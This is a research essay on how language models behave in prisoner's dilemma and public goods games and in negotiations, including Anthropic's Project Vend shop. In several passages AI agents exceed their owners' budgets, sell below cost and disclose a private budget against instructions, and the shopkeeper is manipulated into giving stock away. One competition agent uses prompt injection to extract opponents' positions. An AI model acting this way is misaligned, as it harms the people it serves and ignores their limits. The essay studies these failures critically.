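It can be hard to tell whether a model's soft offer in a price negotiation reflects kindness or poor bargaining. Contributions in public goods games are easier to interpret, because contributing lowers the giver's own payoff in that round whatever the others do. A model that contributes has therefore misread the rules, is acting to help the group, or, in a repeated game, is contributing so that the others will give in return.

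### Early models were nicer than people

The first evidence of unusual generosity came mostly from the prisoner's dilemma. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play it repeatedly against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving of opponents who defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Because the opponents moved at random, they could not reward cooperation, so each cooperative choice lost the model points. Llama 3 played more like people do, and was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

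In the same year, Mei and colleagues published a behavioural Turing test of whether ChatGPT's choices in economic games could pass for a person's. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), they found that GPT-4's choices were distributed much like people's in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, but that models tended to be more cooperative and altruistic where they differed from people.

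Many open models still fit this description. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports that they generally cooperated more than people, and that the gap was widest when partners changed from round to round. People cooperated in 28.5 per cent of decisions in that setting, while several models exceeded 80 per cent. The models knew that their partners would change, and the partners had no memory, so the models could not have been building a useful reputation.

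### Twenty-five models that no longer agree

Affonso's experiments show how far models have since diverged. In them, 25 models from seven developers played 51,906 trials of 38 games. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each pairing. The other nine, which include the developers' most capable models, faced only the fixed strategies, once each. The table shows how often each of seven models cooperated, as a percentage of rounds.

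| Model | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
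| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The most cooperative models, Anthropic's four larger ones, cooperated in essentially every first round and then played something close to tit-for-tat, so their overall cooperation rate of about 70 per cent depends heavily on how often their opponents cooperated. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B behaved most strangely. It cooperated after 22.2 per cent of defections but only 14.3 per cent of cooperative moves, so an opponent could do better by defecting.

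Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is. Anthropic's larger models fit this conclusion, as they all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, but the two versions of its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated only about 39 to 40 per cent of the time. The conclusion fits OpenAI and Google much less well, as their models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent respectively.

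Some of the gap in cooperation between Haiku and Opus comes from their opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72 per cent of the first nine rounds, and Haiku's in 50 per cent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, and had responded to each move as it actually did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37 to 51 per cent. Opus's rate was 68 per cent, so this would close nearly half of the gap. The calculation is only rough, because some opponents were cooperating in response to Opus's own cooperation.

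### Newer models can be more or less cooperative

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. Among the even smaller Nano models, cooperation fell from 15.1 per cent in the GPT-4.1 generation to 1.5 per cent in the GPT-5 generation. Cooperation rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3.

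These trends do not hold consistently for larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. How often one model cooperates is therefore a poor guide to how often the developer's next model will, and all of these models now have successors.

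Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The warning is sensible, but defection actually rises from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, which is slightly less than double. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

### What happens in the last round

Every model's prompt included the fact that the game would last ten rounds. In the tenth round, when only 10 to 20 per cent of people usually cooperate, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated between 56 and 59 per cent of the time. That is too cooperative compared with either the equilibrium or the human average.

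Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He also accepts the simpler possibility that they do not apply backward induction to these games. The numbers fit this second explanation well. If Opus 4.6 copied its opponent in round ten as reliably as it did earlier, about 59 per cent of its opponents would have to have cooperated in round nine to produce its last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent. That is quite plausible, since opponents cooperated in 72 per cent of the first nine rounds overall. So the model may have kept following tit-for-tat without adjusting for the end of the game.

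Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Affonso compares this to a player who builds a good reputation and then exploits it. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same, falling from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, although Affonso presents the drop as a Google pattern. Anthropic's larger models did not all hold steady either, as Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent.

An average over ten rounds would hide these differences. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 look fairly cooperative overall, but a partner who trusted either of them in the last round would almost certainly lose out.

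### The headline rates say little about public goods

Affonso's main text describes the range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the table behind it pools ten "cooperation games": four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others. One of the others is the El Farol bar game, in which players want to go to a bar only if it is not too crowded. It is hard to say which choice in that game is cooperative.

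In the three public goods games, four players each contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. Affonso's tables do not separate these games from the rest, but the pooled averages limit what each model can have averaged in them. If all ten games count equally, GPT-5 Nano cannot have averaged more than 5 per cent in the public goods games, even if it defected in every round of the other seven, so it was a free-rider there too. Claude Opus 4.6 could have averaged anything from 5 to 100 per cent, so its high overall score is not evidence that it gives generously to a shared pool.

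Affonso defines the cooperation rate as the share of rounds in which a model "chose the cooperative action", which works for a choice between two options but not for a contribution of, say, 3 tokens out of 10. The description of the rules is also ambiguous. Affonso writes that the total is multiplied by the MPCR and shared equally. If the prompts put it that way, with an MPCR of 0.8, then 10 contributed tokens would shrink to 8 and each of the four players would receive 2. Giving nothing would then be best for both the model and the group.

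### Groups of copies often give more as the game goes on

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides much clearer evidence. Groups of four copies of the same model played ten rounds with 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.4, the same numbers as in the worked example at the start. Eleven open models of at most 32 billion parameters completed 30 games each. The table gives their average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, their cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and their offers in an ultimatum game.

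| Model | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Prisoner's dilemma cooperation | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | 7% | 50% |
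| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% | 83% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | 94% | 47% |

In the first round, eight of the eleven models gave about as much as people do on average. Bin Tareaf took the human average to be 50 per cent and decided in advance to count anything within 10 percentage points as a match. But the models may have matched only because half is an obvious number to pick. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in the first round of every game, whereas people's contributions vary widely.

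The similarity disappeared as the game went on. People start near half and give less over time, but seven of the models gave more, three did not change and only Qwen3-32B gave less. By the last round, the average across the eleven models had risen from 57 to 74 per cent. Bin Tareaf's benchmark for people in round ten is 15 per cent, and Burton-Chellew and West's data imply about 27 per cent. Ten of the eleven models exceeded both figures, so they gave too much compared with both people and the equilibrium. Qwen3-32B gave too little compared with people but matched the equilibrium exactly.

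A model that gives generously when it has no other way to affect the group can turn punitive once it has one. In another version of the game, players could spend a point to take three points from someone else after seeing what everyone had contributed. This option usually makes people contribute more, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

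Teo found a similar upward drift in an independent experiment with the same endowment, group size and MPCR. He tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models at six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with 96 people who had played in St. Gallen, Switzerland. He also varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the output, the numerical precision, and whether the model was a base model or one trained to follow instructions. That made 360 combinations.

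The St. Gallen players gave 0.91 tokens less in each successive round, or about eight tokens less by the end. But the models' average contribution rose at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. In the few combinations where giving fell, it fell more slowly than it did among people. When Teo announced the final round, the 32B model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, while people tend to cut back at the end.

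The 32B model could adjust to others when Teo told it their average contribution and asked what it would give. For each extra token in that average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, much like people who cooperate conditionally. The smaller models responded less. Teo concludes that a model picks a level of giving that suits the type of game and then sticks to it, without learning from each round.

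The make-up of the groups may be another explanation. People who cooperate conditionally give less when they meet free-riders, but a model playing with three copies of itself may never meet one, because all four tend to start at about the same level. Teo's direct question gave the model low averages that it might seldom have seen during a game. Testing generous models in groups with free-riders would help separate these explanations.

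### What happens when giving costs less, or the prompt is in Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a player loses by contributing, using multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. Three copies of a model played ten rounds, and in each round every copy either contributed 10 units or kept them. The researchers ran the game in English and Vietnamese with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The next table is calculated from the payoff formula.

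| Multiplier | MPCR | Net cost of contributing 10 | Each player's gain if all three contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 19 |

Contributing nothing is the equilibrium in all three cases. At a multiplier of 2.9, though, a player who contributes loses only a third of a unit and adds more than 19 units to the other two players' combined payoffs, so a little goodwill would be enough to justify giving. At 1.1, the contributor loses 6.33 units and adds only 7.33 to the others' combined payoffs.

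In the first three rounds, players contributed about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. They contributed more when the multiplier was higher, in both languages and in most rounds. Contributions started somewhat higher in English and fell gradually, while in Vietnamese they often dropped steeply in the early rounds and ended lower. Contributions collapsed in the final rounds, and the three copies increasingly made the same choice, usually to keep their money. Mistral's copies were almost unanimous by round ten.

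These starting levels are close to the human first-round average of 49 per cent, so they are not evidence of unusual generosity by human standards. Like people, the models gave more when the return was higher and gave less over time. Their contributions collapsed late in the game, which may put them below the human average, although people have not played this exact version. The early contributions were still too high by the equilibrium standard. They also seem inconsistent with the prompt, which told each agent, "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff".

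The prompts could also assign the agents personalities. Agents described as selfish contributed about 2 per cent of the time with Claude, 1 per cent with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. Agents described as cooperative contributed far more, and their contributions differed between English and Vietnamese by as much as 29 percentage points with GPT-4o, but hardly at all with Mistral. The round-by-round averages combine the personalities, so a starting level near 50 per cent may partly reflect a mixture of selfish and cooperative agents.

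Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts bring out ideas of fairness from the training data, while Vietnamese prompts bring out more cautious or self-interested behaviour. Their prisoner's dilemma results do not consistently support this. In the main text, models follow a strategy of always defecting more often in Vietnamese than in any other language except Arabic. In the appendix, they cooperate unconditionally most often in Vietnamese and always defect most often in English. A difference in translation, or a weaker grasp of payoffs in Vietnamese, could also explain the gap in the public goods game. Each model was run only six to ten times per condition, so the evidence for a cultural explanation is weak.

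### Why contributions fall in some experiments and rise in others

The difference in instructions is probably an important part of the explanation. Huynh and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own payoff, and contributions fell. Bin Tareaf's main experiment used a plain description of the player and neutral wording, and contributions mostly rose. The set-up can have a large effect. GPT-4o nearly always gave its whole endowment in Li and Shirado's one-round games, but was among the models that started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent here. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the instruction alone, including the number of rounds and the assigned personalities.

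*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced a public goods game with incidental themes such as "Teamwork" or "Taxation". The themes changed how much the agents contributed at first, but by the fifth round both groups had moved closer to giving half, which again seems to be the models' default.

Cooperation also depends on the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) divides models into four types in public goods games where players can sanction each other: those whose groups become more cooperative, those whose groups become less cooperative, those that never change and those that swing back and forth. The free-riders were mainly reasoning models. Nearly all the evidence for rising contributions comes from small, open, non-reasoning models, so the most capable commercial models may not behave the same way.

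### Is there a single agreeable trait?

Affonso found that cooperative and uncooperative models made similar demands when bargaining. If one trait made models agreeable in general, the more cooperative models should have made smaller demands.

The evidence that cooperative models bargain just as hard as others is weaker than it seems, because it comes from games between models, which only the 16 mostly cheaper models played. The most cooperative of these, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. The comparison leaves out the Claude models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the results, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent in a game where both sides name a share at once, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which is the pattern a general tendency to cooperate would produce.

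The game may also hide differences in how much models care about the other player. Even a purely selfish player who expects the other side to ask for half will ask for half, because asking for more would lose the deal. Similar demands may therefore show only that most models understand this risk.

Bin Tareaf's results are stronger evidence against a single trait, because the same model often cooperated in one game but not in another. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but always gave everything in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed nothing by the end of the public goods game. Across the eleven models, those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma gave slightly less in the last public goods round, but the correlation of about −0.3 is too weak to mean much in such a small group. Qwen3-8B and Gemma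 2 were giving all or nearly all of their money by the end of the public goods game, yet offered only 22 per cent in the ultimatum game, little more than half of what people offer.

Some of these scores may not reflect a stable disposition. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options in the prisoner's dilemma, without changing the wording or payoffs, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Affonso randomised the order of the options, so this problem should not affect his averages.

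Anthropic's larger models are still the best evidence for a broad trait, since they cooperated often and at almost the same rate across four versions. Among the three developers with the most models in the study, Anthropic's models also had the highest average trust score, and they offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, at least as much as people do. But a pattern in one developer's models is not a general property of language models, and GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, which also learned from human text, hardly cooperated at all.

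## When is generous play a mistake, and what does it cost?

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates readily and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever does, but neither habit is a mistake in itself. A free-rider does well among players who keep giving no matter what, and badly among players who stop giving once someone takes advantage of them. Whether generosity costs a model money depends on who else is playing and whether the players will meet again.

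### How much can an opponent gain?

Exploitability puts a number on the opening that a strategy gives to an opponent. Let s be the strategy, and let u(b, s) be what an opponent earns by playing b against it. Then:

exploitability of s = highest possible u(b, s) − the opponent's payoff in equilibrium

In the 20-point public goods game, with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, everyone keeps their 20 points in equilibrium. If one player always contributes all 20, the others still do best by keeping everything. The contribution becomes 32 points, or 8 for each player, so the contributor ends the round with 8 and each opponent with 28. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 28 − 20 = 8 points per opponent per round. Together, the three opponents gain 24 points, and the contributor loses 12.

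An opponent who meets three such contributors collects 8 points from each and ends with 44. The table gives the payoffs for every mix of players.

| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each extra contributor's 20 points become 32 in the pool, which adds 12 points to the group's total, so groups of contributors earn more. But a free-rider always earns 20 points more than the contributors in the same group.

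This creates a problem for experiments in which a model plays only with copies of itself, such as Bin Tareaf's and Teo's. If all four copies contribute unconditionally, each earns 32 and looks like an excellent player. If a free-rider replaces one copy, the remaining three earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. A company that compared the four agents' earnings would choose the free-rider. If every company did the same, each would earn 20.

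With one free-rider in the group, each contributor still earns 24 points, more than the 20 they would earn if nobody gave. With two free-riders, each contributor earns only 16.

### When does contributing pay?

Contributing can earn a player more points in a repeated game if the other players' contributions depend on it. The simplest such strategy is grim trigger, in which a player contributes until someone else keeps their money and then never contributes again.

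Suppose three players use grim trigger, and after each round there is a chance q that the game continues. The fourth player can contribute every time and earn 32 a round, or keep everything, earn 44 once and then get 20 in each later round. The game lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, so contributing is at least as good when:

32/(1 − q) ≥ 44 + 20q/(1 − q)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − q gives 32 ≥ 44 − 24q, and therefore:

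q ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5

The numerator is what the player gains by keeping the money once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff in that round and the payoff in each round after cooperation has collapsed. If q is 0.9, contributing earns 320 points on average and free-riding earns 224, but if q is 0.3, free-riding earns more, about 53 points compared with about 46. The payoffs in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma give the same threshold, (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

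The threshold falls quickly as a higher multiplier reduces what a player loses by giving. In Huynh and colleagues' three-player game it would be about 0.86 at a multiplier of 1.1, 0.25 at 2.0 and 0.02 at 2.9. But their game lasted ten rounds, and if everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction means that no such threshold exists. Contributing in the early rounds can still benefit a player, but only if the others are conditional cooperators who haven't reasoned backwards from the end.

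Under grim trigger, a contributor who stops giving punishes the other contributors as well as the free-rider, and one mistaken move ends cooperation for good. Three players could instead agree to tolerate one permanent free-rider and stop giving only if one of the three stopped. Each would earn 24 a round by keeping the agreement, or 36 once and 20 a round afterwards by breaking it, so the chance of another round would have to be at least (36 − 24)/(36 − 20) = 0.75. Tolerating a free-rider can therefore be rational, but it requires a longer relationship.

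Exploitability can also mislead as a measure in repeated public goods games because, unlike in chess or poker, both sides can gain. With q at 0.9, the best response to three grim-trigger players is to contribute every time, which earns 320 points instead of the equilibrium 200. The formula therefore gives grim trigger an exploitability of 120, even though its users also earn 320 each. Against three unconditional contributors, the best-responding opponent would earn 440 while the contributors earned 240 each. A test for harmful generosity should therefore report what the strategy earns against its best-responding opponent, as well as what the opponent gains.

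### Tests against equilibrium and hostile opponents

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a study in the 2026 listings of the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies this kind of test to auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough that researchers can calculate the equilibria. It compares the models' results with equilibrium play and pits the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, yielded to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

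Only the study's abstract is available, and it includes no model names or figures, so the size of the losses is unknown. The public goods result may also be less alarming than it sounds, because even a model that gave only as much as people do would fail the equilibrium test. Losses to adversarial opponents would be much better evidence of a harmful weakness.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had models bargain with each other and found that an agent could earn significantly more by pretending to be desperate or by insulting the other side. A bargainer who concedes to either tactic gets nothing of value in return. GPT-4 was generally the best negotiator in this older study, so current models may resist these tactics better.

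Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, suggest an alternative to testing a model only against itself. They treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game, estimate how the models perform against one another, and look for equilibria. Even if a soft model does well against copies of itself, everyone choosing it would not be an equilibrium if one user could gain by switching to a tougher model.

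### What a weaker agent costs its owner

When a model bargains for someone, that person pays for its concessions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated this cost in simulated consumer purchases. The negotiations used 50 products sampled from 100 real ones, which ranged from electronic devices to cars and houses. Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Only the buyer knew the budget, which ranged from 80 per cent of the wholesale cost to 120 per cent of the retail price.

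To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
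| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak sellers earn 9.5 per cent less on average and that weak buyers pay roughly 2 per cent more. The first figure understates the damage to a seller because it measures the fall in price, not profit. Suppose an item costs the seller $80 and retails at $100. At a 6 per cent discount it sells for $94, a profit of $14. If that price drops by 9.5 per cent, to about $85, the profit falls by nearly two-thirds, to about $5. The dollar averages also depend heavily on the most expensive items, since the average payment was above $1.2 million in every pairing.

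The choice of seller affected the average discount much more than the choice of buyer did. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8 per cent of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9 per cent of the time as a seller. GPT-4o-mini overspent least often, at 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini sold below cost least often, at 0.3 per cent. The researchers deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where the only correct result is no deal, so an agent that is too reluctant to walk away can make these errors.

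Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked early on about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure.

The researchers also found that average discounts were almost 9 percentage points larger at the best budget level for bargaining than at the worst, and they warn that agents may bargain lazily for wealthy users. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to close a deal within budget, while a richer buyer can also accept the full price.

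These losses look more like incompetence than kindness. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, similarly found that more capable models captured more of the available surplus and more reliably refused contracts that would have left them worse off than no deal.

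Refusing too many offers also reduces total profit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average profit per deal as a seller, but it closed few deals. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per deal with the number of deals and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

### Anthropic's generous shopkeeper

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real goods and real customers. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Anthropic's messaging system. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits and avoid bankruptcy.

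Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to an expensive tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

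The biggest single fall in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes that it then priced below what it had paid. Anthropic's chart of the shop's value covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Generosity is hard to separate from carelessness in this case, because Claudius had quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, which a wish to please customers doesn't explain.

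Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too quick to grant requests. It also blamed poor tools and instructions. *Project Vend: Phase two*, published in December 2025, describes a second phase in which Anthropic changed both. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, look up prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.

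Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the checking procedures among the most effective changes, but it also changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and the employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so the improvement can't be credited to any one cause.

A second agent, the shop's "CEO", was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the CEO approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost a shop more than discounts. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of the CEO, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

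Determined customers could still take advantage of the system. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try both versions of the shop, and they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anthropic still suspected that training for helpfulness caused many of the problems, and compared the agents' outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is the developer's informed guess, since neither phase compared Claude with a version that lacked this training.

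### Losses that owners may not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that ordinary bargaining losses are not obvious. In December 2025, 69 employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend and no human involvement once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, it secretly gave each person's agent an even chance of running on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the much more capable Opus 4.5.

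For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

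Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers requested. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, so firm instructions may matter more elsewhere.

The price gap between the two models also seems to conflict with the idea that cooperative models bargain softly, since Opus 4.5 cooperated much more than Haiku 4.5 in Affonso's games.

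### The case for warm negotiators

The best evidence that an agreeable manner can improve a negotiator's results comes from a competition led by MIT researchers and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair negotiation was over price alone, but the other two involved several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The first report covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management.

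The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest), then compared the scores with the results.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
| Own points per deal, several terms | Fewer | More |
| Own points overall, several terms | More | No significant difference |
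| Other side's satisfaction | Higher | No significant difference |

Warm agents did better overall in the lease and job negotiations because they reached agreement more often. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 80 per cent of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a harder one reaches a deal in 60 per cent and earns 55. The warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the harder one 33. If the warm agent earned only 40 points per deal, it would average 32, less than the harder one.

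MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* goes too far in presenting this as a consistent victory for warm agents over cold ones. Warm agents got worse terms when they did agree, and the first report claims an overall gain in their own earnings only for negotiations over several terms. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection (hiding commands in its messages) to make opponents reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for the other side's satisfaction.

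Goodwill counted towards the competition's rankings, but no agent remembered an opponent from an earlier negotiation, so the financial value of goodwill is unknown. A supplier with long-standing customers might profit from it, but someone selling a single chair probably wouldn't. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, and people who asked for a friendly agent may have written better instructions in other ways.

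An agent can also be warm without conceding much. The agent in the best all-round entry had instructions to analyse priorities, set a walk-away price and plan a strategy before speaking. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, and ranked above 93 per cent of agents for the value it claimed and above 97 per cent for how satisfied the other side was.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their results with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which "nice" strategies did best at the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The winner, tit-for-tat, used no language and answered every defection by defecting in return.

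### Conditional cooperation and unconditional concession

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are conditionally generous. The table below shows the value of that condition over ten rounds of the 20-point game. Each column is one player's strategy, and each row is the strategy of the other three.

| The other three players | Always contribute | Contribute until someone keeps their money | Never contribute |
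|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 320 | 320 | 440 |
| Contribute until someone keeps their money | 320 | 320 | 224 |
| Never contribute | 80 | 188 | 200 |

Among free-riders, a conditional contributor loses 12 points in the first round and nothing after that, while an unconditional contributor loses 120. Among other conditional contributors, the conditional contributor earns 96 points more than a free-rider would. It gives up a large amount only against players who never defend themselves, from whom it could have taken an extra 120 points. Conditional cooperation is often the better choice for an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet.

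Similarly, a seller who bargains by cutting the price in return for a larger order or faster payment is cooperating conditionally. Claudius gave discounts to people who merely asked, and its customers learned to ask again.

A conditional strategy only protects a player who can tell when the other side has defected. In Affonso's games, the prompt listed every earlier choice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely cooperated after a defection. The same model ran the shop for part of the second phase, where customers took advantage of it without saying so, through friendly requests or plausible stories. One persuaded Claudius that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO. The shop's more effective defences let Claudius see what each item had cost before agreeing to a price and collect the money before placing the order, so it didn't have to judge anyone's motives.

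## Why would learning to predict human text make a model agreeable?

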